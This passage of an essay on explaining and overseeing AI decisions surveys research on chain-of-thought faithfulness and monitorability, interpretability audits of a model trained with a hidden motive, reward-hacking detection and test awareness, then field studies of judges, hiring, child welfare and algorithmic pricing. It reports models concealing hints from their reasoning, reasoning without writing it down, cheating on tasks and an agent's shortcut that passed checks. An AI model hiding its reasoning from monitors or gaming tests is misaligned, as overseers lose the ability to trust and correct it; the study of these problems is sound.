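One way to get a faithful explanation is to build a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). One of her example models predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. This short set of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

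Anyone with the file can work out that model's prediction by hand, and people can object to the model before a court uses it. Many would object, for instance because it treats young men differently from young women.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong some of the time. If it matched the model in every case, it would be a simple model that could replace the complex one. If it matches in 90% of cases, in the other 10% it explains a decision the model did not make. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age and criminal record, many different models usually fit about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Firms have little reason to look for them, because a secret model is easier to sell. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a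 readable one performs as well.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and for some tasks they clearly are. No short list of rules is enough to interpret a mammogram or a letter of complaint. Bainbridge had already noted that restricting a computer to methods people can follow may mean giving up better ones. Suppose a readable model gets 5% of 100,000 claims wrong and an opaque one gets 4% wrong. The readable model makes 1,000 more mistakes, but it could still leave fewer uncorrected if its mistakes are easier to find. If staff correct 30% of the readable model's errors and 10% of the opaque model's, 3,500 remain with the readable model and 3,600 with the opaque one.

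Rudin's rule applies only where a readable model does as well as an opaque one, so much of the dispute is about how often that happens. A firm can find out by building both. An insurer could also have a language model read the documents and fill in a form, then use a short list of rules to decide whether to pay. The model's reading would stay opaque, but the insurer could explain the decision, and a person could check the form against the documents.

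### Explaining a complex model afterwards

A firm that already has a complex model can try to explain the model's decisions from outside. One common method makes many slightly altered copies of the refused claim, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which details matter most for claims close to this one. For images, other methods produce a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the output.

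Engineers who test a system by changing one detail of a case at a time can miss a cause, even when they carry out the test correctly. Imagine a system that refuses any claim from a customer who has recently moved, and any second claim within a month. A customer who has recently moved and makes a second claim within a month is refused on both grounds. If the engineers change only the address or only the number of claims, the system still refuses, so they could conclude that neither matters. Changing several details at once would reveal both causes, but with a few hundred details there are far too many combinations to try.

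*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that produce maps highlighting the parts of an image behind a model's decision. The researchers replaced what an image model had learned with random numbers, so it could no longer recognise anything, and made the maps again. A map that explained the model's decisions should have changed completely. With some well-known methods it barely changed, which means those maps had mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture. This flaw would not have been apparent from the original maps alone.

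### The reasoning a language model writes out

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, which look like the explanation a maker needs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety, because people can search the chain of thought for signs that a system intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

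Researchers can use a hint to test whether the written steps are faithful. They give the model a multiple-choice question, and it picks B. They then ask the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written steps mention relying on it.

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the count of answers changed by a hint needs a correction. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options, the hint always points to an option that the model did not pick at first. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the other two on 40. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, about 20 of the switches to the hinted option were also due to chance, and the hint caused the other 180. If the model's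 reasoning mentions the hint in 45 cases, the disclosure rate is 45 ÷ 180, or 25%.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often models that used a hint to answer a question disclosed it in their reasoning. The average rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. When the hint involved something improper, such as information from unauthorised access to a system, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that disclosed it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. An insurer that relied on such reasoning to learn what drove a refusal would usually have missed this kind of cause.

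Those models are now old, and the test is hard in one respect, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. But if a model cannot do a long calculation without writing out the steps, those steps have to contain much of the work, and someone who reads them will learn a good deal. How much a model can do without writing is therefore important, and newer tests measure it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used mathematics problems to test how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model AISI had tested earlier managed problems of about 6 minutes. On these problems, the amount of reasoning that can go unrecorded grew more than sixfold, but it is unclear how far this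 applies to insurance claims or medical records.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result does not show how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

OpenAI's view of models' ability to control their written reasoning changed within the year. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of control as reassuring. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that models better at predicting text could also solve more without writing, and that training by reward or on text from other models could give them more control over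 what they wrote. OpenAI's researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

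Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when reading its written reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. The training helped in all three cases where earlier training had made the reasoning less useful, and it also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models without that problem. This is promising, but reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it. If a claims system wrote "this looks like a refusal" before every refusal, a reader could predict each refusal without learning why the claim was refused.

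### Reading the numbers inside

Engineers can also study what happens inside the model, which turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then back into words. They can record every activation, but people can't understand the numbers by reading them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that turns activations into text.

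The tool uses two further copies of the model. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, on the idea that a description must hold the right information if someone can recover the original from it. The score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

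A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 means they match the originals perfectly. The tools in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activations missed 20 to 40 percent of the variation. Even a perfect score would not prove the descriptions true, because the formula doesn't measure whether the words mean the same thing to the second copy as they do to a human reader.

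Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions of a model's internal activity by editing one and checking whether the output changed. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before the model had written the next line, the descriptions referred to a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" then became the model's most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, but that is still good evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the output.

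The descriptions also contain invented details. One referred to someone "wearing my white jacket" when the text mentioned no jacket. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but can't check a statement about the model's internal reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other means.

In a harder test, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit of a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to find the motive. With the new tool, and without access to the training data that had caused the problem, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other instruments for studying the model's internals.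 The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time on a model known to have a hidden motive. The tool also takes a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation, and a long document has thousands of activations.

None of this is a complete account of how a model works, which was for years the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough as a main line of defence. One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative,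 as Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

For a long time, the standard explanation of the difficulty was that networks have more concepts to store than neurons, their basic units, and so store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In one image model, a single neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers tried to separate the concepts by training a second model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that such models can leave unpredictable gaps and that someone must still interpret their output.

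In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. In one image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in very large models also make sense. If this is right, researchers can study a network directly without untangling it first.

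*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives some independent support for this. Single neurons used to detect harmful text did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. But the engineers would need to know much more than what each neuron does to explain why a system refused a claim. Related work by the same programme found that models store even single facts across many neurons, so the engineers would still have to work out how a large number of them combined in that case.

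Narrower tools can detect a bad decision without explaining it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that appears when a model is cheating on its task, and a detector that needs little compute and picks up the signal while the model runs. Engineers can use such a detector to block a bad result, but it would not explain why the model cheated on that task and not on another.

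### Right answers from unsound steps

Explaining what an AI agent did means explaining a series of actions. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh (Data & Society, 2026), describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Its results were within the permitted margin, and the laboratory at first counted the task as a success. When the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

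The difference matters for the next batch of flies. Suppose the speeds of ten flies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres per second, and the margin is half a millimetre per second. A fly picked at random will then be within the margin of the average only about one time in seven. A firm that tested the agent once and got lucky, as the laboratory did, would wrongly expect it to be right every time.

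Another fault would have been harder to see. The laboratory's software labels each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs without an error message. The researcher usually checks the labels by plotting the left and right legs to see whether they alternate, as they should in a walking fly, but they alternate even when every label is off by one frame.

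Keeping more records does not solve this by itself. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person with a map and a list of the birthplaces could probably answer the question in less time. Passi and Singh also doubt the value of asking the agent to explain its own work, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

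Passi and Singh conclude that oversight depends on knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time to prevent harm. In the fly task, someone would have to know that agents take such shortcuts, see that this one had, be able to require an average for each fly, and step in before anyone used the result. They found that builders put most of their effort into intervention, since a confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. But without knowledge, observation, and control, a person has no good way to decide when to press the button, so the review becomes nominal.

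### What the makers lose

A maker who cannot explain a system's decisions also has trouble predicting them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of a system that identifies threats and flags an unarmed person. The mistake may go no further if a human decides what happens next. But if the system can act by itself, its makers would want to keep it out of situations where it makes such mistakes, and they may not know which situations those are. Wood and Rebera regard nearly all systems trained on large amounts of data as opaque in principle as well as in practice. "In principle" seems too strong, given how much of these systems' workings researchers have recently managed to read, but what people may understand later is little help to a firm that must decide this month whether to deploy a system.

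Testing a model's behaviour is the obvious substitute for explaining its decisions, but it works less well if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's tool found signs of such recognition on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of sampled real conversations. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. These findings make good test results weaker evidence that models will behave well in real use, though they do not show that the models behave worse there.

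Engineers can repair a fault when they find its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led the engineers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, so they knew which data to correct. If engineers don't know the cause, they can only train the unwanted behaviour away and hope it does not return. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

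A maker can still vouch for a system it cannot explain, but this is also harder. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. A maker can likewise vouch for an error rate on past cases, for limits on what the system may access and for a record of what it did. But aspirin stays the same, while developers may retrain a model within weeks or months. Wood and Rebera point out that this sometimes happens before anyone could finish reviewing the previous version. The maker then has to gather the evidence again, and until it does, its assurance applies to a model that customers no longer use.

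## Studies of machine decisions in real use

### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers who plant a dangerous command in an experiment know it should be blocked, but real decisions seldom come with an answer to check against. Nobody finds out whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come back to court, how a rejected applicant would have done the job, or whether someone refused a loan would have repaid it.

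Suppose a machine rates 1,000 defendants as low-risk and would release them all. A judge releases 800, and 80 of those (10%) miss a hearing or commit a crime. She jails the other 200. If those 200 were no different from the rest, 20 would have misbehaved, and releasing all 1,000 would also have led to a 10% misconduct rate. If she had noticed real warning signs and half of the 200 would have misbehaved, the rate would have been 18%. The court's records would be the same in both cases, because the 200 were in jail and nobody saw what they would have done if released.

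One way round the problem is to compare judges. Many courts assign cases by shift, so judges see a similar mix of defendants more or less at random. Say a second judge releases 90% of the same kind of low-risk defendants, and 12% of those misbehave. Releasing ten percentage points more has raised the misconduct rate by two points, so a judge who released everyone would presumably see about 14%, which is the machine's rate. That implies that 60 of the 200 people in jail would have misbehaved, so the first judge had noticed some signs of risk, though the other 140 would have caused no trouble. The estimate assumes that the misconduct rate rises in a straight line with the release rate, but this assumption matters less if some judges release nearly everyone.

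If a firm introduces a machine at some sites before others, researchers can also compare the sites that have it with those that don't yet.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared lenient and strict judges in New York City. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because records showed how those defendants behaved after release. An algorithm then chose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce pretrial misconduct by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to about 42% fewer people with no more misconduct. No judge had seen the algorithm, so the simulations show what would happen if it made every decision.

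Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a score and could overrule it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct even if she chooses them badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

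effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did worse than a coin flip would have. The 90% figure depends on the random assignment of cases, without which the same data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

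The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they considered mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

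It would be hard to let only the good judges overrule the score, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them, even with an average of about 600 cases each. The judges also had little chance to add anything. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The result is strong evidence against letting judges use discretion under such hurried conditions, but weaker evidence about judges who have time to ask questions.

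A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. This let them measure the change in errors without knowing the total. In a hypothetical 1,000 cases without the score, the judge releases 750 people without bail, of whom 600 behave and 150 do not. In another 1,000 cases with the score, she releases 740, of whom 600 behave and 140 do not. Because the cases are assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. She releases 600 of them each time, so she also requires bail unnecessarily from about the same number in each group. In this example, the score therefore prevents about 10 errors per 1,000 cases.

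In the real trial, with about 1,900 cases, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. Always following the recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made, both on missed court dates and on new violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model as a replacement, and it too did worse than the judge, though any model from 2024 is now far out of date.

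The two studies disagree partly because of strictness. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the score, the formula would have required cash bail in 36.5% and the judge required it in 25.2%. Many of the formula's errors were requiring bail unnecessarily. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Dane County might get better results from the same score with a more lenient threshold. How many missed hearings bail must prevent to justify one unnecessary bail requirement is a matter of judgement in Agrawal and colleagues' sense, and a court can decide it separately from who or what makes the predictions.

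Advice can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the recommendation. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) finds that, across the research as a whole, such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The two findings are compatible because most cases are not marginal.

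### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring records have the same gap, and *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) addressed it in several ways. It studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, and workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. Longer stays matter in these jobs because workers received weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

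Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as a manager hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was not hired. The exception rate is the number of such pairs divided by the most that were possible. If two greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, there is one such pair out of a possible four, so the rate is 25%. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% less time, after adjusting for the site and the mix of applicants.

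Their most direct check filled in some of the missing outcomes by using applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired from the same pool in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. If the managers had seen promise in the people they favoured, those people should have stayed longer than the ones they passed over.

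The firms did not assign discretion at random. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager whose green candidates all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern where there were at least as many green candidates as jobs, which makes refused offers a less likely explanation. They also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers in the six firms with output data. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager who works with each new employee for a year may well judge better.

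### A machine that conducts the interview

Interviewing takes up much of a recruiter's time and belongs to the information-gathering part of the decision loop. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested what happens when a machine takes over the interviewing and people keep the final decision. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for other companies, on entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned 67,056 of them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice of the two. The main comparison uses the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a person or to the AI.

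Of the applicants who spoke to the AI, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those who spoke to a recruiter. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. These figures count everyone who was randomised, including people who got no offer, so the missing outcomes don't bias the comparison. About 60% of the recruiters surveyed had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

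Jabarian and Henkel suggest that the AI's interviews were more consistent while still responding to each applicant, which gave recruiters less noisy information to judge. The difference in coverage was small, though, with 42% of the AI's interviews meeting their standard for being comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. Recruiters may also have marked the AI's interviews differently because they had not conducted them, whereas they had conducted the human-led interviews they assessed. More generous marking alone would have brought in weaker workers, however, and the additional hires stayed. The revised version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports no fall in their productivity.

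Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and 3.30% of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those who spoke to a recruiter. But 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected 7%. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* adds that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, so some of the saved labour went into checking them. A month is also a short time to judge a hire. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm, which also renewed the research partnership.

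The trial supports taking people out of the questioning, but recruiters made every hiring decision in all three groups, so it does not test taking people out of those decisions.

Kaya and Bogers compared how evenly men and women appeared on candidate lists at the Danish job portal Jobindex. They divided a qualified woman's chance of making the list by a qualified man's, so a result of 1 means parity. Lists made by recruiters alone were fairer than lists made by the AI alone, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for themselves. Differences between the jobs may explain part of this, but a firm that judged its system only by how long hires stay would not notice such a gap.

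### Staff who resisted wrong scores

The best field evidence for human discretion comes from a software fault in a tool used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records. For some time, a glitch fed it wrong values, often zeros, so the staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions in 11,802 cases, some from before the tool arrived.

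Staff treated cases with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the screen blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred for investigation almost 60% of those the tool had underrated, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones and for 15% of the rest. Without that second result, the first would show only that staff agreed with the corrected score, which could itself be wrong.

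Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, which a worker could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked this way and 57% of those marked by mistake. Many of the scoring errors were small, so most of the displayed scores were still a reasonable guide.

Differences in information, experience and task help explain why these workers did so much better than the bail judges. The judges mostly relied on the same report that contained the algorithm's inputs. The call workers had heard the caller and could open the county's own records, where the values that the glitch had turned to zero were still correct. They had also done the job for years without a score. The judges were trying to improve on an algorithm that worked as designed, whereas the call workers had to notice that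 one had broken down.

Human discretion can reduce errors when a system is broken but add them when it works. Suppose discretion adds 2.4 errors per 100 cases while a system works properly and prevents 15 per 100 while it is broken. It then reduces total errors only if the system is broken more than about 14% of the time. Few organisations would tolerate a system that broke down so often, so they might do better to look for the breakdowns directly. In Allegheny County, a routine comparison of the tool's inputs with the records would have exposed the zeros. But such checks find only the faults somebody has thought to look for, and the call workers had received no warning about this one.

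Better predictions can fail to improve decisions when nobody decides in advance how much a machine's advice should count. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated a pilot in which a city department ranked restaurants by their likely hygiene violations. The department tried a simple algorithm and a more sophisticated one. Both predicted violations much better than its usual approach, but its decisions did not improve, because inspectors had authority over where to go and often departed from the ranking. Some did so to serve the department's other aims, though the departures did not improve outcomes. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues also contacted 55 departments, and all of them, including those that had tried ranking by data, left inspectors considerable authority.

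The department could make the ranking binding. Or it could find out what the inspectors were trying to achieve and build that into the ranking. If an inspector skips a distant restaurant to fit in three nearby ones, a better algorithm would take travel time into account. The department could also require inspectors to follow the ranking for most visits and let them choose the rest. Their choices would then turn up violations that the algorithm had not predicted, and provide inspection results for restaurants that it would have passed over.

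### Skills that fade

All of these comparisons treat people's ability as fixed. The Allegheny staff had learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start afterwards will be as good at spotting its mistakes. Deskilling, the loss of an ability after a machine takes over the task, could turn a good reviewer into a poor one even if the job description stays the same.

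The most discussed evidence comes from a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

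The study was observational, and its critics have other explanations. Venet Osmani, who researches AI in medicine, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the 28.4% before it arrived, although randomised trials have generally shown that such AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients. Three months is also very little time for doctors who have each done thousands of colonoscopies to forget how to do one. They may instead have got used to a prompt on the screen and looked less carefully without it, which a few weeks of unaided work might correct.

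That distinction between lost skill and lapsed attention matters for Mitchell and colleagues' wider argument that oversight "degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge, so supervising weakens the abilities it requires. Beginners may never acquire these abilities, and experts are also at risk, especially when they work slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. They cite research in which such programmers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

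The evidence they gather is uneven. Some of it concerns boredom and fatigue, which a break can cure. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't study supervisors, and a difference in brain activity during a task doesn't show that an ability has been lost. No study they cite follows supervisors of AI agents for years to test whether they get worse at catching errors. The claim is plausible and fits what Bainbridge saw in control rooms, but for AI agents it is still largely a prediction.

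Most of the proposed remedies would be worth trying even if the prediction is only partly right. A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the machine's. Staff can alternate between assisted and unassisted work, take turns on long tasks and do part of the job unaided to stay in practice. Employers can give the review to someone who does not gain from approval, and drop targets that reward volume. Some of these measures do not depend on the reviewer being alert at the time. But people may not like the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to limit reliance on the machine.

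They also respond to the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that clearer explanations and fuller logs would help, but argue that somebody has to read them, which takes the same attention and judgement that the work wears down. They answer the suggestion that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has yet demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway. The second point is weak, because a legal requirement for review is not evidence that review does any good.

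### Prices that nobody agreed on

The studies so far assess a machine by its effect on the organisation that uses it and the people it decides about. Some effects appear only when competitors also use machines, most clearly among petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and stations must report every price change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had no list of the stations that bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster reactions to rivals.

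Stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 9% on average if they had competitors nearby, but not if they had none. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same when only one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted.

The pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits software that only helped stations to understand their customers, since a station without rivals should then have gained too. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and make €80. One cuts its price by a cent, sells 1,300 litres and makes €91. Once the rival matches the cut, both are back to 1,000 litres and make €70. If the rival takes six hours to react, the station that cut its price gains €66 before then. If the rival's software reacts in five minutes, the station gains less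 than €1 and has little reason to cut. The delay of a year suggests that the software learned this from experience, though Assad, Clark and colleagues could not inspect it. They allowed for the fact that stations chose whether to adopt the software by using the adoption decisions of each brand's head office, which depend less on conditions at a single station.

Margins can rise without anyone at the two stations talking to each other or knowing why. An owner who sees higher profits has no reason to investigate. Drivers pay for the higher margins, though they had no part in either station's decision to stop setting prices by hand. Having a person set prices again at one station would not obviously help, because that person would watch the same rival and see that price cuts no longer pay.

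Rental housing in the United States is a different case because the landlords' software had access to competitors' private data. In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords. The complaint alleged that competing landlords supplied confidential information about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. Staff could reject a recommendation, but the department alleged that RealPage made it easier to accept one, including through a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. If so, the software discouraged staff from using the authority they formally had.

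Higher rents alone would not prove coordination, since software that responds well to the market should raise rents when demand is strong. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords with such software did respond more to the market, raising rents faster in good times and lowering them faster in bad ones. But they concluded that coordination fit the data better than independent pricing, and estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and would train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. The terms deal with shared data, which the German petrol stations apparently did not need.

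## Usage records and surveys of how far people have stepped back

Coding agents have settings for automatic acceptance, as RealPage's rent software does by the Justice Department's description. The companies that run the agents can count how many programmers use these settings. Such counts are the most direct measure of how much decision-making people have handed over, but they cover only one kind of work. Surveys of managers cover many industries, but managers may not know what their staff actually do, and a firm where human review is only a formality can truthfully report that it has it.

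### What programmers approve and what they let through

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people approve without reading. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would refuse 0.01%. Users refuse 3%, which is 300 times as many, so most of their refusals would have to be for other reasons, such as a command that is safe but isn't what they wanted. The trial in which 1,053 testers blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is better evidence of careless approval.

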